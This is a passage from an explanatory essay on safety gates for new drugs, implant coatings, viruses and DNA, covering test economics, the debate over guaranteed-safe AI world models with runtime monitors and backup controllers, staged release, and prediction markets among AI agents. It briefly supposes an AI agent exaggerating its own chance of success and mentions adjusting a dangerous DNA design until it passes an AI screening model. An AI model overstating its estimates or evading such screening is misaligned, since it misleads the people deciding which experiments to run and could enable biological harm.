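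A safety gate can also be worth using when it rejects most good candidates. The test with 90% sensitivity was useless for the implant coating that does $40 million of harm if it is bad. But if a stricter test at the same price passed 30% of good coatings and only one in 1,000 bad ones, using it would be worth $18,500 per coating on average. Unless engineers had some other good reason to believe the false-positive rate was that low, they would have to show it by experiment, which would mean testing about 3,000 bad coatings without a single pass.

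With drugs, safety can be harder to show than usefulness. In the earlier examples, detecting a ten-point improvement took 700 patients, but catching a one-in-1,000 side effect took about 3,000. An ineffective drug with no side effects can still hurt people who take it instead of one that works. The reply is therefore strongest when using a useless candidate has minor consequences and candidates can do harm in only a few, well-understood ways. It is weak for a new molecule that will circulate through every organ for years.

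### The dispute over world models

Guaranteed-safe AI, which pairs proofs with a mathematical model of the world, depends on knowing what harm could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as requiring a model that covers every future effect that matters to the safety specification. Critics say nobody can build and validate such a model for the dangers that matter most.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out design errors for every permitted input, but not a broken transistor or a failed parachute. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

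Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The critics argue that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a whole body for years, starting from measurements nobody can make. They also doubt AI will help in time, because it has improved most at finding proofs, while the hard part is describing the world.

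Supporters reply that a model can be safe to use without being exact. It can give a range instead of a single prediction, for example that a temperature will stay below 50°C. If the real temperature always falls inside the range, a proof based on the model still holds. To show that a virus can't infect people, they say, you could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a patient. It would also block some useful gene therapies, which they accept for the sake of caution.

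That is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but it still depends on software as a stand-in. The software must not miss any pair that really binds, even if someone has designed the protein to evade detection. The check also has to cover other kinds of harm, since a piece of DNA can code for a poison without helping a virus enter a cell. Even after a thousand approved viruses turned out to be harmless, the model could still be wrong, and a single infection by an approved virus would prove that it was.

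Supporters would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple backup controller if events left the predicted range. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still take over safely a step or two later. With the earlier error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a two-step guarantee holds 99.8% of the time, compared with 37% for 1,000 steps. The errors still add up over many short periods, unless the monitor catches each one in time. One sceptic objected that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real, which is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but doesn't justify leaving out the monitor.

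A backup makes sense for an electricity grid, where operators can fall back on a slower, proven controller, but it can't remove a drug from someone's body. Supporters recommend the approach for grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, so the two sides are closer on many practical cases than their argument suggests, and they disagree most about biology.

Engineers can model some physical systems very well. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers could test the same steel under the same loads repeatedly, and collapses were obvious. Researchers have much less evidence about a new molecule.

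Using AI to write the models also brings back the need for trust. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models that a planner could use. Of the 135 resulting models, 134 passed a strict check for whether they ran and were consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't have.

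Some of those mismatches are probably harmless, because two people can reasonably divide the same game into different states. The researchers also turned off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the results worse. Still, these were small games with known rules, and a consistency check missed most of the mismatches. A valid proof based on one of these game models could therefore apply to a different game from the one intended.

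Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone can't show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the sensors, planning or execution. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann accepts that, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The thesis also says that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in front of them, which may mean taking a physical machine apart.

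### Releasing a little at a time

When a full test costs too much, the company can release a candidate to a few people first and watch what happens. Suppose its implant coating has a 95% chance of being good, but would do $4 million of harm if it is bad and every patient gets it. The company starts with 1% of patients. If harm and benefit are proportional to the number of patients, a bad coating does $40,000 of harm before the company withdraws it. If monitoring catches every bad coating, releasing in two stages is worth $93,000 on average, compared with $87,000 for the $8,000 test.

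If monitoring misses more than about 3% of the bad coatings, the test is the better choice. The calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring and the fact that the first patients are test subjects, whether or not anyone has asked for their consent. The phases of a drug trial make this arrangement explicit.

Regulators can extend the idea beyond trials. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a regulator that uses trial results to decide how widely a company may sell a treatment, instead of only approving or rejecting it. For example, a drug with promising but limited evidence might go only to patients with no other option. These patients have less to lose, and their results would help the regulator decide whether anyone else should take it.

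Staged release works best when harm appears quickly, is easy to distinguish from harm that would have happened anyway, and stops once the product is withdrawn. Without a comparison group, doctors may not notice a slight rise in heart attacks, and a three-month first stage will miss any harm that takes years to appear. Staged release also fails if the harm spreads by itself, as an engineered virus could.

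### Sharing out scarce tests

When there are fewer tests than candidates, someone has to decide which candidates to test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes AI agents that weigh an experiment's likely value against its cost before requesting it. They would start with calculations, move on to small studies, and pay for large ones only if the earlier results justified it. This would save a laboratory a lot of wasted work. But an agent that estimates its own chance of success could exaggerate it, as any other proposer could.

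The paper's proposed prediction markets could help with that. Before a laboratory ran an experiment, other AI systems would bet credits on whether the idea was sound. People have used such markets to predict which published experiments would replicate, with some success. The same principle could apply to the system that proposes a candidate. If it gained five credits when the candidate passed and lost 95 when it failed, it would come out ahead on average only by submitting candidates with more than a 95% chance of passing. So if the system was trying to maximize its credits, submitting a candidate would indicate that it estimated the chance of passing at more than 95%.

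Betting has weaknesses, most of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. One person could run thousands of agents under different names to push up the price of an idea. Agents built on the same language model might all make the same mistake. Bets on a drug could take ten years to settle, and bets on candidates that nobody tests would never settle. A laboratory could reduce the problem of untested candidates by reserving some tests for candidates chosen at random, which would also show whether the market had been rejecting good ones.

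Experiments often need several resources at once, so the paper suggests auctions in which agents bid for a whole package. Otherwise an agent might win time on a spectrometer and then fail to get the chemicals it wanted to measure. A market would favour whoever could pay most, which could leave treatments for diseases of poor countries untested. Governments or charities could promise in advance to pay for a successful treatment, as they have done for vaccines.

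Sharing equipment can add capacity without new machines. If ten laboratories each use their own instrument for one day a week, two shared instruments could do the same work in a five-day week, and a third would allow for breakdowns. Tomašev and colleagues expect contract laboratories, which already run tests for drug companies, to offer similar services to AI agents. Evidence from a laboratory that doesn't belong to the proposer is also more independent.

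Test results must still be reported to the gate honestly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that instruments should sign their measurements with a cryptographic key, so that nobody can alter them later. A signature shows which machine took a measurement, but not whether someone put the right sample in it. They therefore also want to withhold part of a discoverer's income until another laboratory, chosen at random, has repeated the experiment.

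Laboratories could save more tests by sharing their failures. The paper proposes a register where they would record coded descriptions of their experiments and sell the details to anyone planning something similar. They would have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if an audit found they had invented a failure. Repeating some failed experiments would still be useful, because an impure ingredient can make a good candidate fail. These are all proposals, and nobody has yet shown that such a market picks better experiments than a committee of scientists does.

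### When the test itself is dangerous

Some tests can do the harm that the gate is supposed to prevent. Some medical tests can injure the patient, so Pauker and Kassirer included the risks of testing in their thresholds. If testing a bad candidate does harm *K*, the value of a perfect test falls to *pB* − *t* − (1 − *p*)*K*. For the implant coating, testing stops being worthwhile once *K* exceeds $1.74 million, which is less than half the harm of releasing a bad coating.

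In 2006 eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412. Six received the drug, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys, and all six needed intensive care. The doctors had dosed the men a few minutes apart. If they had waited a day after the first man, the other five would probably have avoided harm. European regulators later recommended leaving a gap between the first volunteers, which slows a trial but limits the harm it can do.

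Laboratory work has similar dangers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI system looking for better batteries may propose compounds that are explosive or highly toxic. A robot can test a few milligrams behind a blast shield, which keeps *K* small. But before a compound is made, someone still has to decide whether even that amount is safe to make.

With DNA, making the candidate may be the most dangerous step. Companies that make DNA to order compare requests with the sequences of known pathogens, but a new design may not resemble any of them. Tomašev and colleagues want a separate AI system to predict what the sequence would do, and to stop the order and alert a person if the predicted effect looked harmful. They warn that someone could adjust a dangerous design until it passed, or make it on a desktop DNA synthesizer that skipped the check. They suggest using several regularly updated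 prediction models, and building locks into synthesizers so that they make only approved sequences.

When a test could itself cause harm, it needs a second gate in front of it. That gate has to rely on predictions, because it may need to prevent the very experiment that would settle the question. Tomašev and colleagues give a large-scale change to the climate as an extreme case. There is only one planet to try it on, so a full test would be the same as release. If nobody can find a smaller experiment that is both safe and informative, the decision has to rest on predictions alone. Where the possible harm is large enough, the candidate should be withheld, even though this means never learning whether it would have worked.
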